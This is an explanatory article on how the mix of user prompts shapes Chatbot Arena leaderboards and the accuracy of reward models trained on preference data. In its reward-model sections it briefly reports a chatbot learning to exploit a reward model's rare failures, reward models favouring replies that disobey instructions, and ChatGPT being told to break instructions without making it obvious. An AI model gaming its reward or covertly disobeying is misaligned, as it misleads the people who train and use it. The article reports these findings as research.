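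LMSYS fitted a decision tree to find which combinations of criteria mattered most. The algorithm splits the battles by the yes-or-no question that best separates wins from losses, then repeats this within each group. The first split was on whether the user asked for a specific output. Llama 3 won around 60% of battles on open-ended creative prompts and did worst on self-contained reasoning problems, such as logic puzzles. The algorithm favors splits that produce large differences, so it probably exaggerates those differences somewhat.

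Llama 3's replies were also friendlier and more excited than its rivals'. A cheerful tone might help a story more than it would help a wrong answer to an equation, which would fit the pattern across topics. But these traits were only slightly more common in the battles Llama 3 won than in those it lost.

### How much do the category leaderboards differ?

The site now publishes separate leaderboards for categories such as coding, math and creative writing. It computes each one the same way as the main leaderboard, but uses only the battles in that category.

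Li and colleagues used these categories to compare o1-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before replying, with six models that had similar overall results. o1-mini did much better on math and hard prompts but struggled with creative writing. Compared with other top models, Gemini 1.5 Pro was exceptionally good at creative writing and weak at coding. Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model, handled complex prompts well but was weaker at following basic instructions.

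These profiles partly result from the choice of opponents. A model that wins half its battles overall and more than half of those on math must win less than half of the others. "Weak at creative writing" here means weaker than models of about the same overall rank, so o1-mini may still have written better stories than most models on the site. But o1-mini's rank did depend on how much math people asked for.

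Li and colleagues compared whole leaderboards by Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Agreement between two leaderboards is measured here as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means that half of the pairs are reversed. The coding, math and hard-prompt leaderboards agreed more with one another than with the creative-writing leaderboard. The overall leaderboard was closest to the instruction-following one.

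The operators describe all of these correlations as "relatively high" and the differences between categories as fairly small but not negligible. So the main leaderboard will usually be good enough for someone who wants to avoid poor models and has no particular task in mind.

A high correlation across a long list is weaker evidence of agreement about the top models, however. A list of 100 models contains 4,950 pairs, and most are easy to order because one model is much stronger. If two such lists were identical except that each consecutive group of six models was reversed, their correlation would still be about 0.9, even though someone choosing among the top six would find them ranked in opposite orders.

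Leaderboards also differ by language. Those for languages written in the Latin alphabet were more similar to one another, the Chinese leaderboard was closest to the Japanese one, and the Korean leaderboard correlated more weakly with the rest. As with topics, both the voters and the prompts differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of language on the models' performance.

### Close models can change places

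Arena's *Studying the Frontier* gives an example from December 2025 in which two models swapped places depending on the prompts. On general prompts, xAI's Grok 4.1 led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points, 1465 to 1460. On expert prompts, a category for the most demanding requests, Opus led by 105 points, 1545 to 1440.

Expert prompts make up about 5.5% of the total. If the general scores cover them too, Opus must have trailed by about 11 points on the other 94.5%, and the two models would have tied if the expert share had been about 10%. A fairly modest change in who visited the site could have put Opus ahead.

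The smaller gap also takes far more evidence to establish. A 5-point lead means winning 50.7% of battles, and it would take roughly 19,000 direct battles to distinguish that from an even contest. A 105-point lead means winning about 65%, and 45 battles would be enough.

A larger share of expert prompts would favor "thinking" models, which reason at length before they reply. Arena compared 42 of these models with 97 others. The median thinking model scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the median for the others was 9 points lower. There were large exceptions, including Opus 4.5, whose non-thinking version gained more than its thinking version.

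The prompts themselves may account for the differences, whoever wrote them. Arena attributes the differences to the higher standards of expert users, but according to LMArena's changelog, the category selects prompts by depth of reasoning and specificity, which doesn't check anyone's qualifications.

Sometimes the top models' scores are so close that their order means little under any prompt mix. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, from a set of Arena data changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. Both votes were on programming questions, and in both the later version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model. A small change in the prompt mix could have had the same effect.

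An apparent reversal can also be due to chance. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) used about 55,000 Arena comparisons to estimate how the order of five models changed with prompt length. The estimated ranks changed as prompts got longer, but the uncertainty also grew. Beyond a certain length, the votes no longer supported any particular order among several of the models. Category leaderboards have the same problem when a category is small.

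### Fifty-three topics in the 2025 votes

The site's own categories leave many subjects out, so Jung and colleagues built a more detailed classification of 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast from April to July 2025. A small language model first wrote a short English description of each prompt, so that the grouping would depend more on what people wanted than on their wording. The researchers then turned the descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 400 clusters with the k-means algorithm.

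The researchers tried between 100 and 600 clusters and settled on 400. More clusters gave more specific topics but left fewer votes in each, which made the models harder to tell apart. A larger language model then grouped the 400 clusters into 53 middle-level categories and 8 broad ones, and the researchers corrected the result by hand, moving 13% of the clusters.

For each of the 53 categories, they ranked the models by win rate and compared that ranking with the overall one. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation:

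ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks, Σd² is the sum of d² over all the models, and n is the number of models. If n is 53, we can convert the correlation into the typical distance (the root mean square) that models move between the two rankings. For two unrelated rankings, this distance would be about 22 places.

| Category | Correlation with overall ranking | Typical move |
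|---|---|---|
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 | 14 places |
| Web frontend | 0.70 | 12 places |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 | 11 places |
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | Over 0.93 | Under 6 places |

Two of the three topics whose rankings correlate least with the overall ranking are technical, while the ranking for home maintenance is close to the overall one. The topics that depart most from the overall ranking are therefore not always those that ordinary users care about and programmers don't, so knowing that a site has too many programmers isn't enough to predict which of its results won't apply elsewhere.

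Some of the movement in rankings is noise, because win rates are less reliable in smaller categories and even a random sample of votes would not reproduce the overall ranking exactly. Jung and colleagues reduced this noise by pulling extreme win rates towards the middle when there were few votes. But a fair benchmark for a correlation of 0.60 would be the correlation from a random sample of the same size.

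Noise is especially likely to explain the results for simple queries. The dataset contains over 1,000 prompts that are only a greeting, and voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, although the replies often hardly differed.

The result for data processing is harder to attribute to chance. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for this category. Chance would be more likely to raise the rank of one model than of three from the same developer. Jung and colleagues asked a language model to explain the votes, and its explanations consistently cited Claude's correctness and precision with structured data. These explanations are only weak support, since language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice.

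The clearest case is minimax-m1, which ranked 19th overall and first in math. It won 138 math battles and lost 30, a win rate of 82%. To test whether chance could explain such a gap, the researchers used the two-proportion z-test:

z = (w₁ − w₂) / √(w(1 − w)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the model's win rates inside and outside the category, n₁ and n₂ are the corresponding numbers of battles, and w is the win rate over all battles. The result was above 8. Even in a search of the roughly 2,800 combinations of 53 models and 53 categories, a value above 5 would almost never occur by chance.

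This strength barely raised minimax-m1's overall rank because math is a small part of the mix. If math makes up 7% of prompts and the model wins half of its other battles, winning 82% instead of 50% of its math battles would raise its overall win rate by only 2.2 percentage points, or about 16 Elo points.

Even a ranking limited to the relevant topic measures what voters prefer, which may not be what a user needs. When two language models judged only one of two replies to a math problem correct, voters who picked a winner chose that reply about 74% of the time. Minimax-m1 ranked first by votes but fourth by accuracy. On prompts about political and historical disputes, Kimi K2 ranked 16 places lower than it did overall, though the sample was small, and voters may have been judging its opinions as much as the quality of its answers.

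### Letting people set the weights

Jung and colleagues also built a tool that lets people choose their own prompt mix. One side of the screen shows a tree of topics, where users can select a category, leave out some of its subtopics or give it double weight. The other side ranks the models by their results on the chosen prompts and updates as the choices change. Users can also open the prompts behind any figure.

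Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models tried the tool in 45-minute interviews. Each had to pick the best of ten models for a task such as customer service or tutoring. One person who considered Claude Opus the best model found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they had selected. Another found that a broad category that had seemed relevant contained subtopics unrelated to their work.

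Several participants made sensible corrections that a formula alone would not have made. One ignored a 100% win rate because it came from very few battles. Another discounted a model's trouble with comparing decimals because the students who were meant to use the model could do that themselves.

These results are encouraging, but the participants did not use the models they had chosen, so the study can't show that they chose better than they would have from the main leaderboard. Jung and colleagues also warn that people may set weights that reflect narrow aims or an incomplete understanding of the task. Someone who already prefers a particular model could keep adjusting the weights until that model came first.

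Choosing prompts doesn't change who voted on them. Scale Labs, which runs the rival leaderboard Scale Showdown, reports that software engineers and non-experts prefer different families of models for coding tasks. Experts and non-experts also ask different questions within the same field. Doctors, for example, ask about clinical treatment and patient care, while other people ask about fitness and self-diagnosis. A hospital that used only the health prompts from a public site could therefore still get a ranking based on the wrong questions and voters. PRISM's comparison between its three instructions avoids this problem because the same people voted under all of them.

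### When the mix changes over time

The prompt mix on Chatbot Arena has changed in language as well as topic. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The Chinese share rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025.

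A model that wins 52% of its battles in English and 45% in other languages would win 50.3% overall with the 2023 mix and 49.0% with the 2025 mix. Its rating would fall by about 10 Elo points, from just above average to just below, even though its win rates in English and in other languages stayed the same.

The design of the site can also change the mix. The version that opened in May 2025 lets visitors continue a conversation with two new models after voting, and about 30% of votes in the 2025 data came from these later rounds. Arena found that including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

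The preceding conversation may explain this more than the follow-up questions do. In later rounds, models continue from a reply that another model may have written, and the Gemini models did better when that reply came from another Gemini model. This difference would not show up in a prompt mix described only by topic.

In September 2025, LMArena began to mark some scores as preliminary. The label applies to models that it tested anonymously before release, and remains until enough new votes come in. LMArena says it does this because scores may shift as people's prompts and votes change after a launch.

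### When a model leaves before the mix changes

Shifts in the prompt mix cause a further problem if some models stop taking part. The Bradley-Terry model can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as they faced common opponents. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. But this inference can fail if A and B were compared on coding prompts, and B and C on prompts asking for poems.

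Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. They set the chance of winning for each pair on each task. Model B, for example, had a 90% chance of beating D on the first task but only a 20% chance on the second. The simulation ran for 1,000 battles, mostly on the first task, and then for another 1,000 in which the second task gradually took over.

In one version of the experiment, all four models stayed to the end. In the other, D left after the first 1,000 battles, but its earlier results still counted. When D left early, A and D ranked lower than when all four models stayed, and B and C ranked higher.

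B's results against D help explain this. If the two had met equally often on both tasks, B would have won 55% of the time, a lead of about 35 Elo points. On the first task alone, it would have won 90%, a lead of about 380 points. Once D was gone, B's record still included its wins on the first task, but not the losses it would have had to D on the second.

The simulation shows that this kind of error can occur, but not that it is large on the real site. Singh and colleagues chose the probabilities, including the fall from 90% to 20%. The differences between topics that LMSYS found for Llama 3 are far smaller and would cause smaller errors.

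The conditions for the problem do exist. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing visitors 205 of 243 public models, including 87.8% of open-weight models (which anyone can download) and 80% of proprietary ones. The remaining models kept collecting votes as the prompts changed. In April 2026, Arena published the full history of its leaderboards, which should help researchers see how retired models' scores have changed since their retirement. To measure the error directly, they would need to bring some retired models back and collect new votes.

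### How Arena's leaderboards changed in 2026

The mix shifted again in May 2026, when LMArena began counting votes from one-model chats that it turns into battles partway through. Prompts in these chats are longer, harder, and more likely to involve coding and detailed instructions, according to the site's changelog.

The operators found two biases in the new votes. People favored the model on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. To correct for both, the operators added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula that estimate the size of each bias and separate it from the models' scores.

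Neither term adjusts for the change in prompts. The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals, but they also move the scores towards how models perform in long technical conversations. This improves the leaderboard for someone who wants a model for such work, but may make it less relevant to someone who wants help with letters.

Arena has divided its rankings more finely. In November 2025, it added an expert leaderboard and eight more for occupational fields, such as law and government, medicine and healthcare, and business and finance. In February 2026, it split its web development ranking between single-page sites and larger applications. The same month, after analysing more than 4 million prompts for image models, it wrote that "a single global leaderboard no longer captures the full picture" and introduced categories for image models too. It also launched Max, a service that picks a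 model for each prompt.

Most of these changes help only people who look for them. According to Arena's help page, the leaderboard defaults to "Overall", and visitors have to open a menu to find the expert and occupational rankings. In September 2026, Arena redesigned its overview page to show how models perform across categories.

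## What does a skewed prompt mix do to a reward model?

The harm depends on what the reward model can learn. If it can learn what people prefer on every kind of prompt, a skewed mix only makes it less precise on the rare kinds, and more data will fix that. But if it relies on a cue that people favor on some prompts and not on others, such as a longer reply, it learns the preference from the common prompts and applies it to all of them. More data from the same mix doesn't help. In experiments, reward models are usually less accurate on a dataset they weren't trained on, but the raters and replies tend to differ along with the prompts, so the results don't show how much of the loss the prompts cause.

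### When more data is enough

Suppose 80% of the comparisons used to train a reward model are on coding prompts and 20% are on casual questions, such as what to cook for a friend. A company wants to use the model in an app where the proportions are reversed. People's preferences on any given prompt are the same in the training set and the app, so this is covariate shift.

The training loss is an average over comparisons, so it splits into one part for each kind of prompt:

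L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₖLₖ

Here p₁ is the share of comparisons on the first kind of prompt, L₁ is the average loss on those comparisons, and so on. Each average loss is smallest when the model's predicted probabilities match how often people choose each reply. A model flexible enough to minimise all these losses at once also minimises L, whatever the shares, as long as none is zero. With unlimited data, such a model would therefore make the same predictions whether it was trained on 80% coding prompts or 20%.

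Real datasets are finite, so estimates for the rare kinds are noisier. Suppose the only thing to learn about each kind of prompt is how strongly people favour the longer of two replies. A convenient measure is the log-odds, log(w / (1 − w)), where w is the share of comparisons that the longer reply wins. Zero means no preference, and a negative number means that people tend to prefer the shorter reply. With n comparisons, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of a chance error) is about:

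1 / √(n w(1 − w))

If the longer reply wins 38% of comparisons on casual questions, the log-odds are about −0.5. A training set of 10,000 comparisons would include 2,000 on casual questions, so the standard error of this estimate would be 0.05. If casual questions made up only 1% of the set, the standard error would be 0.21, and the estimate could easily be wrong by 40%. Collecting four times as many comparisons would halve the standard error.

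The skew doesn't make a reward model favour coding as a subject, either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to every coding prompt wouldn't change any predicted vote. A reward model's average score on a subject therefore doesn't indicate how well it judges replies on that subject.

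### When different prompts share a cue

Most reward models are language models with an added output for the score. They don't learn a separate rule for every kind of prompt, so a feature such as length, formatting or a confident tone can affect the score on any prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which tests a way to weaken such cues by reweighting the training comparisons, describes them as genuinely predictive of the chosen reply in the data where the model learned them. A reward model that uses these cues is therefore fitting its training data correctly.

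Suppose a simple reward model gives the longer reply b points and the shorter one none, whatever the prompt. On coding prompts, the log-odds of preferring the longer reply are +1.0, so it wins 73% of the time. On casual questions, they are −0.5, so it wins 38% of the time. The training set is 80% coding prompts and 20% casual questions, so the longer reply wins 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 38% = 66% of all comparisons. The loss is smallest when the model's predicted probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−b)), equals this share.

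| | Training set | App |
|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts | 80% | 20% |
| Casual questions | 20% | 80% |
| Comparisons the longer reply wins | 66% | 45% |
| Best value of b | +0.67 | −0.21 |

The trained model always picks the longer reply, so it is right 66% of the time in training and 45% of the time in the app. Reversing its choices would make it more accurate in the app. Its average loss there is 0.78, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every reply the same score.

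Adding a million more comparisons from the same mix would only make the estimate of b, +0.67, more precise. The best value of b changes sign when coding makes up about 35% of prompts, and any training set with a larger share of coding prompts would teach the model to favour longer responses.

The model's main limitation is that it uses a single value for both kinds of prompt. With a separate value for each, it would be right 71% of the time in training and 64% in the app. A developer who tested only on held-out comparisons from the training mix would see 66% instead of 71%, and might not notice the problem.

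*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a similar result for replies. If no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each reply occurs in the data. For example, people might prefer reply A to B, B to C and C to A, and no scores can put all three pairs in the right order. The theorem doesn't cover prompts, but both results arise because a model that can't fit every case fits the common ones best.

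### Does length really point both ways?

The coding and casual figures are invented, but some real datasets differ in much the same way. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured, in six preference datasets, how often the preferred reply was also the longer one. The labels favour helpful replies in three of the datasets and harmless replies in the other three.

| Dataset | Labels favour | Preferred reply is longer |
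|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, helpful part | Helpfulness | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Helpfulness | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 56% |
| Anthropic HH, harmless part | Harmlessness | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 38% |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | 34% |

Longer responses are more likely to be preferred in the helpful part of Anthropic's data (+0.36 in log-odds) and less likely to be preferred in the harmless part (−0.28). A reward model with a single weight for length, trained on equal amounts of both, would set that weight close to zero and ignore length, even though length helps predict preferences in each part. A balanced mix can therefore prevent a large error in either direction, but it doesn't teach the model when longer responses are preferred.

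The voting instructions or the raters differed as well as the prompts, so these figures don't come from a pure covariate shift. But a flexible enough reward model could still learn from the prompt when to favour longer responses.

### How much do reward models adjust to the prompt?

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this by keeping the replies fixed and changing the prompt. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four replies in different styles, then four narrower prompts, each designed to make a different reply the best one. For a request to define armed robbery, a short, formal reply suited a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suited a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

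A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four replies in the same order every time, so it would find the best reply for 25% of prompts and order 50% of the pairs correctly. Among the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the highest scores were 49% for finding the best reply and 70% for ordering pairs. So reward models do adjust their rankings to the prompt, but far from perfectly.

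The test has limits. Language models wrote the material and did most of the checking, and people inspected a random 20%. The specific prompts also make the desired style fairly clear, while someone asking a chatbot for a recipe rarely mentions how formal the answer should be. Because Zhou and Li tested finished reward models, their results don't show whether a different prompt mix in training would have helped.

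An older study suggests that some reward models hardly use the prompt. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) altered prompts and replies so that they made less and less sense. Accuracy fell more when the replies changed than when the prompts did, and even random prompts lowered it less than expected. Non-English prompts barely reduced accuracy as long as the replies stayed in English.

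A reward model that does nearly as well with a random prompt must be judging replies mostly by features that it treats the same way whatever the prompt. The training mix matters most when a model judges this way. Those features worked on the replies in that test, where unfamiliar prompts seemed to do little harm, but they could fail where people want something different. The result is therefore only limited reassurance for anyone with a skewed dataset.

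### How optimisation enlarges the error

Developers use reward models to search for high-scoring replies, so a misjudged cue does more harm than its effect on accuracy suggests. For example, the earlier reward model that learned +0.67 for length might be used on casual questions, where the true value is −0.5. This example assumes that reply lengths follow a bell curve, that each standard deviation of extra length counts as one step of the cue, and that nothing else about the replies matters.

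In best-of-n sampling, a developer generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score, which here is always the longest. The table compares that reply with one of average length.

| Replies generated | Typical length of the chosen reply | Predicted share who prefer it | Actual share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 standard deviations above average | 67% | 37% |
| 16 | 1.77 above average | 77% | 29% |
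| 100 | 2.51 above average | 84% | 22% |

The harder the developer searches, the better the results look according to the reward model and the worse they are for users.

Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes which replies the chatbot writes. It usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. In this example, the best solution shifts the whole bell curve of reply lengths by 0.67 / β standard deviations. The average reply becomes 2 standard deviations longer if β is 0.33, and 6.7 standard deviations longer if β is 0.1, which is probably beyond anything in the training data.

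In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of optimisation, with the same six existing reward models, to improve a small chatbot's answers to personal questions in three subject areas. A larger language model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met criteria specific to the person who asked.

Picking the best of 16 replies improved the score in all 18 combinations of reward model and subject. Reinforcement learning produced some larger gains, but it made the chatbot worse in seven of the 18 combinations. With the largest reward model, the average score rose from 0.136 to 0.179 under best-of-16 sampling but fell to 0.077 under reinforcement learning.

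The researchers set β to zero, which removed the penalty for moving away from the chatbot's starting point. Most developers would be more careful. The experiment also does not establish whether unfamiliar prompts caused the reward models' errors. It does show that a reward model can be good enough for choosing between a few replies and still be a bad target for training.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

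Large changes of subject between training and testing sometimes do a reward model surprisingly little harm. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of training and test sets and trained reward models based on Meta's LLaMA language models, released that year. In many pairs, the test set covered a very different subject or a harder version of the same task, while in others it tested for a particular mistake.

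A reward model trained only on Python programming chose the better reply on 84% of US history questions. Clymer and colleagues took the accuracy reached mainly by training on history examples as the model's limit on history, and the Python-trained model achieved 87% of that limit. Training on easy visual puzzles, written out as text, gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. The underlying language model already contained a lot of information about history, and training on code seems to have been enough to make it use that information to judge replies.

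The results were much worse on the pairs that tested for particular mistakes. In one pair, the shorter reply was always better in training and the longer one was always better in the test, a more extreme version of the length example. This pair is among the 15 that Clymer and colleagues chose for their final benchmark because standard training handled them badly. Reward models also tended to prefer a disobedient reply when the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying.

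Over all 69 pairs, the largest model chose the better reply 66% of the time, but it agreed 70% of the time with a rule that picks the reply to which the original language model assigns a higher probability. Its choices therefore resembled a preference for ordinary-looking text more than a preference for following instructions. The two preferences lead to the same choice on most subjects, which could explain why transfer often looked so good.

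The bad replies in GENIES were also fairly easy to recognise. ChatGPT wrote many of them after being told to break the instructions without making it obvious. A student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 94% of the labels, compared with 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. Recognising a wrong answer may carry over from code to history more easily than judging which of two acceptable answers people would prefer.

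Clymer and colleagues also warn that high average accuracy isn't enough if developers train a chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot may learn to exploit the cases where the reward model fails, even if those cases are rare in the test set.

Transfer between different sets of real users' prompts may be harder. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) tested chatbots on prompts from a different period, user group or region than their training prompts, and compared them with chatbots trained on prompts like those in the test. The mismatched chatbots lost 73% of comparisons on average. The difference between periods was small, with 44% losses and 37% wins, but they lost 88% of the time for both user groups and regions. The paper tested chatbots, which have to write replies, whereas reward models only have to judge them.

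### From Reddit posts to news articles

Few experiments change the prompts while keeping the same raters. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran one in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on the same labelers' choices between summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

They wanted to know whether the training method affects how well a reward model copes with new prompts. One method was to train an ordinary, explicit reward model. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained chatbot still implies a score for each reply:

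r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives reply y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the probability before training, and β is a constant. A reply scores well if training made it more likely.

The explicit reward model was more accurate than the DPO scores on the news articles. It also did better in most other tests on unfamiliar data, by 3 percentage points on average and at most 7. The two were about equally accurate on data like their training set. How much a skewed mix hurts therefore depends partly on the training method, even when the comparisons are the same.

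This difference also affected the finished chatbot. Lin and colleagues trained a small chatbot in several rounds, using prompts from a different collection than the reward model's. After two rounds, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the DPO scores.

The news experiment comes close to changing only the prompts, but news summaries are also a different kind of text from summaries of Reddit posts. Readers may want different things from them, such as more detail or a more neutral tone. Changing the subject of the prompts almost always changes the replies too.

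### Moving between preference datasets

Le and colleagues give the most recent figures on how reward models trained on one dataset perform on another. They trained models on each of the six datasets in the length table, then tested them on the others with the same aim (helpfulness or harmlessness). The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on each dataset's original labels.

| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on either of the other two |
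|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, helpful part | 72.6% | 61.0% and 64.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 67.8% and 71.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | 71.5% and 73.5% |
| Anthropic HH, harmless part | 72.5% | 64.9% and 70.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | 92.6% and 96.5% |
| RAIL | 91.1% | 81.2% and 90.2% |

Comparing models on the same test set is more informative than comparing one model's accuracy across test sets, because some sets are harder than others. Training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 percentage points across this model and a similar one from the Qwen family. The average drop was 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 for the harmlessness ones.

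PKU-SafeRLHF is an exception. Reward models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets were more accurate on its comparisons than one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, and the same happened with the Qwen model. Training data from the intended use is therefore usually, but not always, better.

The paper's main aim was to find out what happens when a small model, rather than a person, labels a larger model's training data. With the simplest training method, using the small model's labels lowered scores on unfamiliar datasets by another 1.2 points, a much smaller drop than the change of dataset caused.

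Le and colleagues acknowledge that the 5.2 points do not isolate the effect of prompts. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens, compared with 162 in the helpful part of Anthropic's data, and its preferred replies are about seven times as long. Several people rated each comparison in HelpSteer3, while UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. A reward model might perform poorly on another dataset because the prompts are unfamiliar, the replies look different or the raters applied different standards.

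### Reward models trained on Chatbot Arena votes

Lin and colleagues also trained reward models on three different datasets and tested each on six. One of the training sets was the early release of Chatbot Arena votes on visitors' own prompts. These are the results for explicit reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small model from Google:

| Test set | Trained on Arena (22,000 comparisons) | Trained on Anthropic HH (115,000) | Trained on UltraFeedback (340,000) |
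|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 74.1% | 67.4% | 74.4% |
| Anthropic HH | 54.2% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 66.2% | 63.9% | 77.7% |
| Nectar | 67.8% | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| WebGPT | 59.1% | 59.5% | 62.2% |
| Summaries | 58.7% | 55.2% | 62.5% |

The model trained on Arena votes was right 74% of the time on other Arena votes and between 54% and 68% of the time elsewhere. Part of this drop comes from the difficulty of the test sets. On WebGPT, for example, none of the three models did much better than 60%. A fairer comparison is with the model trained on the test set's own data, which the Arena model trailed by 16 points on Anthropic HH and 11 points on UltraFeedback.

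Although the Arena data had only about a fifth as many comparisons as Anthropic HH, it produced a more accurate model on UltraFeedback and the summaries. On Nectar, which draws on many sources of prompts, all three models were within 2 points of one another.

UltraFeedback's prompts were curated from several existing collections. The reward model trained on this dataset predicted Arena votes as accurately as the one trained on Arena votes. So a reward model doesn't necessarily need Arena visitors' own prompts, or even human votes, to judge replies to those prompts. But UltraFeedback had about 15 times as many comparisons, and some of its prompts came from ShareGPT, where users had chosen their own. With equal amounts of data, the Arena model might have predicted the votes better.

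Lin and colleagues also tested the three models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. On its safety comparisons, the Arena model was right 38% of the time, compared with 52% for the UltraFeedback model and 74% for the Anthropic HH model. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the Arena model had learned to prefer the wrong response in these comparisons.

Arena visitors rarely vote for refusals, while safety tests often count a refusal as the right answer. The low score is therefore better evidence that visitors' preferences differ from the tests' criteria than that the data has too few unsafe prompts. Collecting more votes from the same visitors on unsafe prompts could lower the score further.

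More recently, Ma, Gao and colleagues trained reward models on Arena data and tested them on their set of personal questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. For each question, a language model wrote one reply that met the asker's criteria and one that was written to avoid them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the second kind scored somewhat lower.

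The Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B chose the right reply 58% to 61% of the time, depending on the subject, while the one based on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did so 69% to 71% of the time. These results can't show how much accuracy the models lost by moving away from Arena prompts without their accuracy on held-out Arena votes for comparison. The right reply in this test also depends on one person's needs, which Arena votes may not teach a model to judge. When Ma, Gao and colleagues gave a strong language model the asker's criteria, it was right about 98% to 99% of the time, compared with only 72% to 76% without them.

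The two Llama models scored roughly 10 points apart despite being trained on the same Arena data, so the choice of underlying model made about as much difference as a change of dataset did in the other experiments. The accuracy of reward models from different studies is therefore weak evidence of whose prompts were better.

### Prompts, raters and replies change together

Each of these studies changes something else along with the prompts, so none compares reward models trained on self-chosen and curated prompts while keeping the raters, the models that write the replies and the number of comparisons the same.

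| Experiment | Prompts in training and testing | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, summaries | Reddit posts, then news articles | The kind of summary |
| Lin and colleagues, six datasets | Arena, Anthropic HH or UltraFeedback, then the others | Raters, models that wrote the replies, amount of data |
| Clymer and colleagues | One subject or task, then another | Kind of reply, and sometimes which cues go with the right answer |
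| Le and colleagues | One preference dataset, then another with the same aim | Raters, labelling rules, length and style of replies |
| Ma, Gao and colleagues | Arena prompts, then personal questions | Models that wrote the replies, what counts as a good reply |

Some of these differences could make the effect of prompts look larger than it is. When the raters also change, a reward model can lose accuracy just because it learned the first group's preferences. Other differences could hide the effect. For example, UltraFeedback's size may have made up for any disadvantage of its prompts when Lin and colleagues tested on Arena votes.

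Meta's Community Alignment dataset would be a good starting point for a cleaner comparison because it has both opening prompts from a list and ones annotators wrote themselves. Researchers could train one reward model on each kind, using only the opening turns and equal numbers of comparisons from the same people. They would need to test both models on both kinds of prompt, since each could have an advantage on the kind it was trained on. Testing them on prompts from the intended use as well would show which kind of training data suits that use better.

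## Do gains on self-chosen prompts carry over to other tests?

Gains on self-chosen prompts sometimes carry over to other tests, but this seems to depend as much on the replies and the training method as on the prompts. Singh and colleagues found that training a small model on Chatbot Arena data more than doubled its win rate on Arena-style prompts but hardly changed its score on a test of general knowledge. They concluded that the gain was specific to the Arena, but the two tests measure such different things that comparing them can't establish this. Other researchers have since achieved large gains on Arena-style prompts by training on WildChat conversations.

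### Three models with different shares of Arena data

Singh and colleagues had reasons to expect that Arena data would mostly improve performance on the Arena itself. They cite a count showing that an early release of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters (roughly 3,000 tokens), which ruled out long documents. A company whose customers upload contracts would learn little from such prompts.

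The researchers made three versions of the 7-billion-parameter base model behind Cohere's Command models, using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. Data from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three training sets. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which focuses on instruction following, multilingual tasks, math and code. Each version trained on around 166,000 examples, in about 1,300 steps of 128 examples each.

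The three versions were tested on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena visitors. GPT-4o compared each reply with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta. The versions were also tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects.
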